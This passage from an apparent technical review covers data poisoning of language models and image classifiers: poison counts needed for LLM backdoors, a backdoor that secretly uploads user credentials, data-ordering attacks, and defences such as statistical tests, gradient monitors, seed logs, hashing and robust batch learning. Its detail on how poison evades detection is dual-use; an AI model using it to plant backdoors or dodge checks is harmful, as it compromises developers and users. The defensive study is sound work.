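The largest experiment on this question suggests that shuffling weakens the attack less than it weakens the test. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the "sudo" backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

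They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

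The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the *perplexity* of each model's output, or how unpredictable the text was. An increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

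This is close to the worst case for a test on the average, because the attacker's k stays the same while n grows, so z falls in inverse proportion to the square root of n. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model trained on roughly 155 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones with d = 1 give a z of 0.02. In the smallest model's training set, they give 0.09. To reach 4.4 on the larger set, the developer would need a score that puts each poisoned document more than 200 standard deviations from the clean average, and could use that score to pick out the poisoned documents individually.

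The formula also gives the largest group in which a test can detect 250 poisoned examples, which is about 3,270 examples when d = 1. Many deliveries of specialist training data could be that small, but no web corpus is. As the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, almost anyone can create the public text that these models learn from, so there is no supplier whose delivery a developer could test. The nearest equivalent is to group pages by website. If all 250 documents came from one site with 3,000 pages, z would be about 4.6.

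Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, chosen datasets. This is closer to the situation of a buyer with a vendor. They used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety in 1,000 give a z of 2.8, which a test would catch fairly often, and ninety in 100,000 give 0.28. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the total from 1,000 examples to 100,000 again made little difference.

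The number of poisoned examples required also depends on the *learning rate*, which sets how much the model changes at each step. When Souly's group raised the learning rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number needed in a set of 1,000 fell from 90 to 20, which lowers z from 2.8 to 0.6. A supplier usually doesn't know the learning rate, so they would have to plan for a low one and supply more poison than may be necessary.

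Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the result as one about simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

### Filling whole mini-batches

An attacker who controls the order of the training data could pack poison into a few mini-batches instead of shuffling it throughout the data. Souly and colleagues tested how well this works on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. The researchers could therefore restart training from the halfway point without repeating the first half.

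The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers trained for 100 steps with mini-batches of 1,024 examples. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned mini-batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned mini-batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

With the same number of poisoned examples in each poisoned mini-batch, the model needed about the same total whether those mini-batches came one after another or with four clean ones in between. It needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned mini-batch contained more of them. Souly's group suggests, as a hypothesis to investigate, that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, most of the examples in a mini-batch with 512 poisoned ones add little, because the model still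 takes only one step on them. The group notes that this increase appears only when each mini-batch contains many poisoned examples, which it doesn't expect in realistic attacks.

If the hypothesis is right, random shuffling helps the attacker. In the pool of one million, shuffling spreads the 250 poisoned examples across about 221 mini-batches, so the model takes about 221 steps that include poison, instead of the single step it would take if the attacker put all 250 into one mini-batch.

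Packing also makes the poison much easier to detect. With d = 1, a mini-batch of 1,024 has a z of 3.2 at 10% density, 8 at 25% and 16 at 50%, compared with an average of 0.008 in the shuffled pool. Souly and colleagues also trained on mini-batches made up entirely of poison, each with a z of 32, starting from three different points in Pythia's training. The backdoor worked well after four of these mini-batches, or 4,096 poisoned examples. That is many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the backdoor and the training conditions were different.

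An attacker who fills whole mini-batches with poison therefore needs more poisoned examples and gives the test a stronger signal. The only advantage is that the model learned the backdoor in slightly fewer steps when poisoned examples made up more of each poisoned mini-batch. That could suit an intruder with brief access to the training system. An outside supplier can use this approach only if the developer trains on deliveries in the order they arrive, so that each delivery fills its own mini-batches.

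The position of the poison in the training data also affects how well the attack works. In the fine-tuning experiments on Llama, poison spread evenly through the data worked best. Poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor.

### How far the number varies

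Later experiments support the idea that the count matters more than the share for some backdoors, but the counts are very different. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to act as a software assistant that secretly uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They ran the training 161 times with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often was, though near the boundary the outcome depended on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

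This is only partial support, because the amount of clean data varied fourfold, against a hundredfold in Souly's fine-tuning experiments. The result is more favorable to a buyer, since a thousand poisoned examples among 3,181 clean ones give a z of about 15. To bring z below 4.4, an attacker would have to hide them in a delivery of at least 52,000 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the attacker needs clean examples. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the installed backdoors also fired on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, which makes them easier to notice.

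Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more ambitious backdoor, meant to make models download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the initial web text, then trained the models with clean data to carry out commands on a computer. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked in the finished model at any of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With poison at 0.1% of the training tokens, or about half a million documents, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the requests that contained a common trigger.

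This doesn't contradict Souly's main result, because Souly's group measured the backdoor straight after the initial training. When they trained Pythia further, targeting the unwanted behaviour, the backdoor almost disappeared. Hu's experiments also don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this attack. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 21% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so random variation could explain much of the difference.

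Under the simple formula, half a million poisoned documents are easier to detect than 250. If the clean documents were as short as the poisoned ones, at about 200 tokens, the corpus would contain 500 million documents and z would be 22 with d = 1. But the poison would shift the average score by only 0.001 standard deviations. Ordinary variation of 0.05 between sources is 50 times as large, so the developer would still have to find a better score or a smaller group.

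*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data. One experiment used 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, for which z is 1.6. The paper also reports that one pass over a large dataset and ten passes over a small one gave similar results with the same number of training steps. This fits the suggestion that the number of steps matters, though the attack is of a different kind.

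The effect of other kinds of poisoning does depend on the poison's share of the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted comments in public discussions that favour one name over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the comments raised the preference for the favoured name by 3 percentage points when they made up 0.001% of the tokens, and by almost 19 points at 0.1%. Fine-tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. In such a comparison, the number of poisoned tokens rises with their share, so the result alone can't show which of the two matters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) separated them and found an attack whose strength depends on the percentage.

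Damage to a model's general quality also grows with the share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. An attacker who needs a fixed share has to add more poison whenever the developer adds clean data, so z grows with √n instead of shrinking. At a share of 1% and d = 1, z is 1 for a pool of 10,000 examples and 10 for a pool of a million, provided the developer knows the clean average precisely enough.

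## What can tests on mini-batches during training reveal?

Shuffling spreads a supplier's poisoned examples so thinly that a test on an average mini-batch has almost no chance of detecting them. Mini-batches are still worth testing because tests at delivery can't detect tampering by an intruder after the data arrives. The developer can also record how the model responds to every mini-batch, which provides evidence that isn't available before training.

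### What a developer can measure at each step

At each step, the training program gives the model one mini-batch and calculates the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the examples. For a model that predicts text, the loss is high when the model gave the words in the example a low probability. The program then calculates the *gradient*, which lists, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, then goes on to the next mini-batch. This procedure is called *stochastic gradient descent*, where "stochastic" means that the examples in each mini-batch are chosen at random.

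If sampling is honest, each mini-batch is a small random sample of the pool, so the developer knows roughly what to expect. The mix of classes is the easiest thing to check. In a mini-batch of 100 pictures from ten equally common classes, each class should supply about 10 pictures, usually between 4 and 16.

A mini-batch's average loss should be within a few standard errors of the model's current average on the whole pool. That average and the spread of the losses both change as the model learns, so the developer has to compare a mini-batch with others from about the same point in training.

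A gradient has a size and a direction. The direction shows which parameters the examples would change, and which way. *Cosine similarity* compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The developer can also measure spread, which is how much the gradients of individual examples differ. Unpoisoned mini-batches have gradients that scatter around the gradient of the whole pool, without favouring any direction.

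These measurements don't remove the problem of dilution, since one poisoned example in a mini-batch of 100 gives a z of only 0.1d.

### When every example is genuine

An intruder in the training system may not need poisoned examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues damaged image classifiers, and planted backdoors in some, using only genuine, correctly labelled pictures. Their attacker controls which examples the model receives and when, which could be done by compromising the operating system, a disk, the storage manager or the sampling software. The researchers note that training assumes random sampling, but that developers rarely test or enforce it.

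The order of mini-batches matters because each training step starts where the last one ended. Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 5. One mini-batch pulls the parameter towards 0, another pulls it towards 10, and each step moves it half the way. If the pull towards 0 comes first, the parameter goes to 2.5 and then to 6.25. In the opposite order, it goes to 7.5 and then to 3.75. The same data therefore give results that differ by 2.5. If each step moved the parameter only 1% of the way, the results would differ by 0.001.

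For a full-sized model, Shumailov's group uses a standard approximation for the parameters after one pass through the data:

θ_end = θ_start − η Σ g_j + η² Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k + smaller terms

θ stands for all the parameters and η for the learning rate. The gradient of mini-batch j at the start of the pass is g_j, and H_j describes how that gradient changes as the parameters change. Of the two sums, only the second depends on the order of the mini-batches, because it covers every pair in which mini-batch k comes before mini-batch j. Since η is small, η² is tiny, but a pass of 1,000 mini-batches contains 499,500 such pairs. Their effects partly cancel out in a random order, but an attacker can choose an order in which they add up.

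The group tested two attacks that use every example exactly once per pass. *Reordering* keeps the randomly formed mini-batches and changes only their sequence. *Regrouping* changes which examples share a mini-batch. The group calls this "reshuffling", although the grouping is deliberate rather than random. The table gives the accuracy on new examples with mini-batches of 32, and the ranges cover four malicious orders. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and AG News is a collection of news articles that the model sorts by topic.

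| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Regrouping | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

On CIFAR-10, reordering lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points and regrouping lowered it by 59 to 64. The regrouping figures understate the damage because they come from the best point in each run, which was the first pass, when the attacker was only observing the data. In almost all later passes, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. The results on news articles are less certain. Each figure comes from a single run, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 15 points for text, compared with 1 to 3 for images.

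Regrouping does more harm because it undoes the averaging within a mini-batch. The average gradient of 32 random examples varies about a sixth as much as the gradient of one example. Regrouping makes the mini-batches differ more from one another, so their order has a larger effect.

A short attack can do lasting damage. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered the mini-batches only in the tenth pass, accuracy was still 3 points lower at pass 100. A developer who tests mini-batches only occasionally could easily miss the attacked pass.

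For the backdoor attack, the group also let the attacker repeat some examples and leave out others. A model learns from the combined gradient of a mini-batch, so genuine examples can have nearly the same effect as poisoned ones if their gradients add up to a similar total. The trigger was a flag-like pattern across the picture. When the attacker had access to the model, it assigned the attacker's chosen label to 91% of test pictures with the trigger (standard deviation 13 points across labels). Without access, the figure was 68% (standard deviation 19 points). With ordinary poisoned pictures, it was more than 99%.

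Those are the best results from three mini-batch sizes. The attack also depended heavily on the trigger: a pattern of white lines achieved at most 34% with access to the model and 18% without, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on normal pictures stayed within about a point of its usual level, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect the flag-like backdoor.

### Which tests could catch a malicious order

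Shumailov's group considers simple countermeasures difficult because reordering and regrouping attacks use every example exactly once. Counting how often each example appears would therefore not reveal them. The design of the attacks suggests which tests could work, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

A test on a single mini-batch should detect regrouping, because the mini-batch is no longer a random sample of the pool. Suppose the attacker fills a mini-batch with 32 examples whose losses average one standard deviation above normal. All 32 contribute to the shift, so α is 100% and z is √32, or 5.7. That would usually raise an alarm even with a threshold strict enough for 1,000 mini-batches. Counting the classes in each mini-batch may reveal regrouping even more clearly, since each mini-batch in the most damaging one-pass attack contained pictures of only one class.

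If an attacker only reorders the mini-batches, each one is still a random sample, so the developer has to test the sequence as a whole. One way is to save a copy of the model at the start of a pass, use it to score every mini-batch, and check whether the scores are related to position. The copy has to stay fixed because a model's loss tends to fall during training, which would create a trend in any order. With 1,000 mini-batches in random order, the correlation between score and position would be between −0.06 and 0.06 about 95% of the time. If an attacker had sorted them by a similar score, the correlation would be close to 1.

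An attacker could also choose an order with no overall trend, so the developer should compare neighbouring mini-batches too. A permutation test that shuffles the sequence works for either comparison.

Ordinary monitoring of training could miss reordering. On CIFAR-10, the reordered runs reached more than 99% accuracy on the training images, compared with 95.5% in the run without an attack, but their accuracy on new images fell.

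Forming new mini-batches for every pass seems to defend effectively against reordering. When Shumailov and colleagues did this, reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points. They also randomly cropped and rotated the pictures again in each pass, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new mini-batches. Regrouping still lowered accuracy by 55 to 80 points.

### Loss and gradient monitors

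Several groups have designed monitors to detect tampering that changes the examples themselves. *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early one, which records the loss on each incoming example and issues a warning if the loss exceeds a threshold. Once the number of warnings passes a second threshold, the monitor checks the model's accuracy. This takes less computing than checking accuracy at regular intervals.

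The design assumes that poison has a high loss and lowers accuracy. That is reasonable for the attacks the group had in mind, which aim to make the model worse. But the design would probably miss the "Good luck!" answers, as would the early accuracy-based filter in NIST's survey.

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the gradients of poisoned and clean training data. They trained a simple classifier on 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats, plus 100 poisoned pictures of dresses with a coat overlaid, labelled "dress". The poisoned pictures had larger gradients than the clean ones. The cosine similarity between the poisoned and clean gradients was below zero, which means that they pulled the model in conflicting directions.

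Backdoor gradients were harder to tell apart from clean ones. Hong's group further trained an existing classifier on clothing pictures, after adding poisoned ones equal to 1% of the data, each with a white square in the corner and the label "coat". The poisoned pictures' gradients were also much larger at first, but the difference faded as the model learned the backdoor. A monitor based on gradients would therefore have to detect this kind of poison early.

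Hong and colleagues averaged the gradients of the poisoned examples separately, which a developer can't do without knowing which examples are poisoned. They used the finding to limit the damage rather than to build a monitor. Their method, *clipping* gradients, caps each example's influence on a training step. In one test, they added 40% as many mislabeled examples as there were clean ones, and clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack, which aimed to do as much damage as possible, and a tight cap increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

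Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, use the pattern of gradients to judge a whole batch. They measure its *intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. Every point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates, for example, but the sheet itself has only two dimensions. One of their estimates uses the distances from a gradient to its nearest neighbour, T₁, and its second-nearest, T₂:

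dimension = 1 / ln(T₂ / T₁)

If a point's second-nearest neighbour is twice as far away as its nearest, the estimated dimension is 1.4, and if it is only 10% further away, the estimate is 10.5. The method averages these estimates over the batch and flags the batch if the average is too far from that of a trusted reference set. The group expected pictures altered to fool a model to have lower-dimensional gradients than normal pictures.

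In the main batch experiment, five simulated clients sent data to a server. One sent clean pictures, and the other four each used a different attack. The method was more than 95% accurate on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. But because four of the five clients were malicious, a detector that flagged everyone would already be 80% accurate if each client counted equally.

Razmjoo and colleagues tested altered inputs to an already trained model, not poisoned training data. They altered every picture in each malicious batch and set the threshold using both natural and altered batches, which a developer facing an unknown attack couldn't do. They acknowledge focusing on attackers who don't adapt to the detector. Each batch came from a single client, so it resembles a delivery batch more than a shuffled mini-batch. The method could suit a buyer who already has a trained model and wants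 to compare whole deliveries by their gradients.

ASSET also compares mini-batches, but its aim is to pick out individual poisoned examples, so it is a per-example filter.

### Checking a whole training run

Weak signals from single steps may become clearer over a whole run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for one scientist to verify that another trained a model as described. For every mini-batch, the trainer records 13 statistics, including the loss, its change since the last step, and the size and shape of the gradient. The trainer also records the size of the gradient in each layer. The verifier does a separate training run and trains an anomaly detector on its statistics. The detector measures how many steps in the submitted run look unusual, and the verifier gives one verdict on the whole run.

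One of the statistics, the *effective signal*, measures how far the numbers in the gradient point the same way:

effective signal = mean² / (mean² + variance)

The signal falls if an intruder reverses the sign of some of the numbers. Reversing a share s of the signs multiplies the signal by about (1 − 2s)², so reversing 10% leaves 64% of it and reversing 30% leaves 16%. The verifier rejects a run if its signal is below 40% of that in the verifier's own run. This check caught every run in which 30% of the signs were reversed, but few of the runs in which 10% were.

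Sign reversal interferes with the training calculation, not the data. Nguyen and colleagues also tested fabricated runs, in which the trainer skipped part of the training and invented the missing statistics. They tested one kind of data poisoning as well, corrupting 10%, 30% or 50% of the training examples, in most cases by giving them wrong labels. They did not test malicious ordering.

The statistics were weak evidence on their own. The group measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad runs caught. After tuning, the statistics scored between 0.43 and 0.61 on three types of network, while rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. Fabricated runs were especially hard to detect, because a trainer can copy statistics from real training. Poisoned runs were easier to detect. On two of the three networks, the anomaly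 detector scored a poisoned run as more anomalous than an honest one at least 98% of the time. But even the mildest of these attacks corrupted 10% of the data, five times the share in the "Good luck!" delivery.

Most of SciCheck's accuracy came from repeating parts of the training. The trainer regularly records the model's state and the order of the mini-batches in a tamper-evident ledger. The verifier picks ten stretches of 50 steps at random, repeats them and checks that the results match. With this check, SciCheck rejected every run with corrupted examples or reversed signs, and F1 rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs on one type of network and none on the others.

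This success wouldn't carry over to a dataset that a supplier had poisoned before delivery. Repeating the steps exposes corrupted examples because the trainer used different data from the dataset that both scientists had agreed on. If the agreed dataset were itself poisoned, the verifier would train on the same poison and get matching results. A malicious order of mini-batches would probably pass too, since the verifier repeats the order that the trainer recorded. The verifier would have to check separately that the order was random.

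The verifier can also miss brief tampering. If the trainer plants a backdoor within a single stretch, the verifier catches it only by choosing that stretch, and the chance of doing so was 1.5% to 12% in these experiments. Most of the models that Shumailov's group backdoored needed only three to five malicious mini-batches. Verification also takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, mainly because the verifier has to do a full run for comparison. Nguyen's group tested networks with at most about 500,000 parameters, and for a model with billions, that much work would be hard to justify.

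### Recording the order and hashing the data

A developer who controls the training system can check the order of the data directly instead of inferring from statistics whether it was random. A random number generator produces the same shuffle whenever it starts from the same number, called the *seed*. The developer can record the seed and have the training program log which examples the model receives in each mini-batch. A separate computer then repeats the shuffle and compares it with the log. Reordering, regrouping and replacement would each cause a mismatch, even if every statistic looked normal. Shumailov and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their sampling came from.

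The seed needs protection too. An attacker who could try a million seeds and keep the most harmful might find an order nearly five standard deviations worse than average, and the log would still match. To prevent this, the developer can fix the dataset first and then take the seed from a source that no one person controls. SciCheck uses the same idea to choose which stretches of training to repeat, since the random numbers are generated only after the trainer has committed to the record.

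A developer can't tell from a log of examples whether somebody has changed their contents, so the developer also needs hashes. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system called VAMP, in which the creator of a dataset signs a file of hashes and can register it in a public ledger. The hashes can cover the whole dataset, chunks of it or individual mini-batches. The trainer can check them once before training or repeatedly during it. Repeated checks are safer against an intruder in the storage system, who could wait until after the first check to alter the data. The paper contrasts this approach with statistical detection, which raises false alarms and misses some attacks.

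Hashing whole mini-batches doesn't detect malicious reordering. Stokes and colleagues assume that the mini-batches stay the same and that the training program only chooses their order at random. A regrouped mini-batch would fail the check because it wouldn't match any of the hashes, but reordered mini-batches would all pass. Reordering also did the most damage to image classifiers when the mini-batches were fixed. It would be better to hash each example separately, form new mini-batches for every pass, and check the order against the seed. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for one million examples would need only 32 megabytes.

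Stokes's group assumes that the machines running VAMP, including their operating systems, are secure, while Shumailov's attacker may have compromised the operating system. The log and the hash check are therefore more trustworthy if they are kept separate from the system that supplies the data and cover the examples that actually reached the model.

Neither a matching hash nor an honest shuffle shows that the examples were clean when they arrived. A log can help here too, because it lets the developer link each training measurement to a supplier. The developer can subtract the mini-batch's average loss from each example's loss, then group the results by supplier. For the supplier with 200 poisoned pairs among 10,000, this gives a z of 2d, compared with 0.1d in a mini-batch containing one of the pairs. The test still works only if the poisoned pairs have an unusual loss or gradient, and results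 from Hong's group suggest that the best time to look is early in training.

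## What can be guaranteed when whole sources are corrupt?

A developer who knows which supplier sent each example can compare the suppliers with one another as well as test each delivery separately. If most of the suppliers are honest, there is a provable limit on how far the corrupt ones can distort what the developer learns, whatever data they send. The limit holds even if the developer misses some corrupt deliveries, because one that looks honest can do little harm by the measure the proofs use.

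### Learning from untrusted batches

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced the standard version of the problem. In its example, a company wants to use data from millions of phones to learn which word people mean when they make a particular typo. Each person types too little for a reliable answer, so the company has to combine their data. People also make slightly different errors, and a few may send false data to embarrass the company.

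In the model, the learner receives many batches of n examples each and must estimate the target distribution p, which gives the probability of every possible value, such as every word. An attacker controls a fraction β of the batches and can fill them with anything, even after seeing all the honest batches. Each honest batch contains independent examples from a distribution within distance η of p. The batches aren't labeled as honest or corrupt.

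Both η and the learner's error are L1 distances. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each value, and it is at most 2. If half of all honest answers use British spelling and half use American, an estimate of 51% and 49% has an L1 error of 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02.

Qiao and Valiant proved that no method can guarantee an error below a certain floor, even with unlimited computing power and infinitely many batches. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, write it as:

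L1 error ≥ η + β / √(2n)

If the attacker controls 10% of the batches (β = 0.1), honest sources are identical (η = 0), and each batch has 200 examples, the floor is 0.1 / √400, or 0.005, which is an error of a quarter of a percentage point in the spelling example. With one example per batch, the formula gives about 0.07.

Jain and Orlitsky use a simple argument to prove that the floor for single examples is actually slightly higher, at β. Suppose everyone uses British spelling, and the attacker replaces 10% of the examples with American ones. The data then look exactly like honest data from a population in which 10% of people use American spelling. That population and the all-British one are 0.2 apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them. Grouping the examples into batches of 200 therefore lowers the floor from 0.1 to 0.005.

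### Why grouping helps

Grouping helps because honest batches vary by a predictable amount. If half of all honest answers use British spelling, the share in an honest batch of 200 varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. An attacker with 10% of the batches could fill them entirely with British spelling, which would raise the overall average from 50% to 55%. But each of those batches would be 14 standard deviations from normal, so the learner could discard them. To blend in, the attacker has to stay within roughly one standard deviation, which limits the shift in the overall average to about 0.35 points.

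A batch with a single answer is either 100% British or 0% British, and both are normal, so the attacker can make every corrupt answer British without standing out. The average then rises by the full five points.

Qiao and Valiant's proof uses two nearly identical populations. If an attacker controls a tenth of the batches (β = 0.1) and each batch has 200 samples (n = 200), British spelling has a share of 49.75% in one population and 50.25% in the other. Batches from the two populations are so alike that the attacker can hide the remaining difference and make the full collection look the same whichever population is real. The L1 distance between the populations is 0.01, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.005 for one of them. More batches don't help, because they only let the learner estimate the same misleading mixture more precisely.

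The η in the formula comes from honest sources differing from the target, not from the attacker. Every honest source could differ in the same direction, and the learner would have no way to detect it. Larger batches don't reduce this part of the error.

### Removing the batches that cause the damage

Qiao and Valiant also found an algorithm whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, but it is impractical. Their proof covers only cases where fewer than one batch in 900 is corrupt, and the algorithm examines every possible set of values separately. With 20 possible values there are about a million sets, and with 200 there are about 10⁶⁰.

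Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm is fast enough to run on a laptop. For a given set of values, such as all the British spellings, it calculates the share of each batch that falls in the set. It uses the median share as a first estimate of the share in honest batches, because an attacker who controls fewer than half of the batches can't move the median far.

The algorithm then checks whether the batches vary too much. If the true share is p, the shares in honest batches have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The algorithm calculates this expected variance from the overall average and compares it with the observed variance. Corrupt batches can move the average substantially only if their shares are far from the honest ones, which increases the observed variance.

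Suppose 90 honest batches of 200 answers use British spelling in 50% of answers on average, and ten corrupt batches use it in 70%. The overall average is 52%, so if every batch had the same underlying rate, the variance of the batch averages would be about 0.00125. The observed variance is about 0.0048, nearly four times as large. If the corrupt batches had a rate of 53.5% instead, the observed variance would be only about 9% higher than expected, which is well within the normal variation for 100 batches, but the attacker would have moved the overall average by only 0.35 percentage points.

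When the variance is too high, the algorithm scores each batch by its squared distance from the median, or zero if the batch is close enough. It then removes batches at random, with higher-scoring batches more likely to be removed, until the total score falls below a limit. While this continues, honest batches contribute at most a twentieth of the total, so each time the removed batch is corrupt with at least 95% probability. The algorithm then looks for another set of values with too much variance and repeats the process. When it finds none, it averages the remaining batches.

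The difficult part is finding the right set of values without checking every possible set. Jain and Orlitsky put the differences between observed and expected variation into a table with a row and a column for each value, then use a known approximation method that always finds a set with at least 56% of the largest excess.

For β up to 0.4 and identical honest sources, they prove that, with enough batches, the error is very likely to satisfy:

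L1 error ≤ 100β √(ln(1/β) / n)

This bound falls with n at the same rate as the floor, and apart from the constant it is higher only by a factor that grows slowly as β shrinks. But the constant of 100 matters in practice. With β = 0.1 and n = 200, the error is guaranteed only to be below about 1.07, which is almost worthless when the maximum is 2. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 23,000 examples per batch. The proof's limit for scoring batches is similarly loose. In the spelling example, a batch of 200 would score zero unless its share was at least 48 points from the median.

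The algorithm did much better in simulations, where Jain and Orlitsky chose its settings by experiment. They compared it with a plain average of all the data and with an "oracle" that was told which batches were corrupt and ignored them. With 1,000 examples per batch and 40% of the batches corrupt, the algorithm was nearly as accurate as the oracle, and its error was orders of magnitude smaller than the plain average's. It still gave good estimates when 49% of the batches were corrupt. Its error grew roughly in proportion to β, consistent with the theory.

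The simulated attacker sent examples from a false distribution. The algorithm easily removed the batches when this distribution was very different from the real one, and the batches did little harm when it was very similar. Jain and Orlitsky therefore tried a range of distances between the two distributions and reported the worst result. That is a fair test of this kind of attack, but a real attacker could also vary the corrupt batches to make them harder to recognise.

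The simulations also had far more sources than most buyers of training data have. The test with β up to 0.49 used at least 80,000 honest batches for only 200 possible values. The proof requires a number of batches proportional to K / (β² ln(1/β)), where K is the number of possible values. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words and β = 0.1, that is about 430,000 batches, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. A company that collects data from phones may have that many sources, but a developer with one batch from each of 100 suppliers could at most study something with a few possible values, such as British or American spelling.

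### From word counts to classifiers

The number of possible values is a serious limit for anything more complicated than words. Many kinds of data, such as measurements on a continuous scale, have infinitely many. Researchers have dealt with this by assuming that the distribution has a simple shape. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) assumes that it is made up of a few smooth pieces. The number of batches needed then grows much more slowly with the number of values, though the algorithm is still slow.

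A later paper, *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020), removed the dependence on the number of values. Its method checks only the sets of values that matter for the task, so the number of batches needed depends on the *VC dimension* instead. This measures how flexible a family of rules is, and equals the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. For rules of the form "the score lies between a and b", the VC dimension is 2. Such rules can pick out either of two points, both or neither, but with three points they can't pick out the outer two without the middle one.

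This also gives a guarantee for *classification*, in which a model assigns each example to one of two classes. If the developer trains on the batches left after the method removes the worst ones, the model's error rate exceeds that of the best available model by at most a constant times β√(ln(1/β) / n). If the developer trained on all the data, the excess could be as large as a constant times β, however many examples each source sent.

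The general result shows that a suitable method exists but doesn't provide a fast one. Jain and Orlitsky's fast algorithms cover data with one number per example, such as a score. With β = 0.1 and n = 200, the guarantee needs about 760 batches for each unit of VC dimension, not counting another unspecified constant. At that rate, a neural network with billions of parameters would probably need far more sources than any developer has.

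Recent work extends the theory without removing these limits. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) adds privacy for each person who contributes a batch, and aims for an error that falls with batch size at the same rate as in Jain and Orlitsky's guarantee. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) covers computers that train a model together without a central server. Its method was tested on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with an attacker controlling up to 20% of the computers. It was about as accurate as robust methods in which every computer communicates with every other, and needed much less communication. Because these are small image datasets, the experiments provide little evidence about large language models.

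### When most sources may be corrupt

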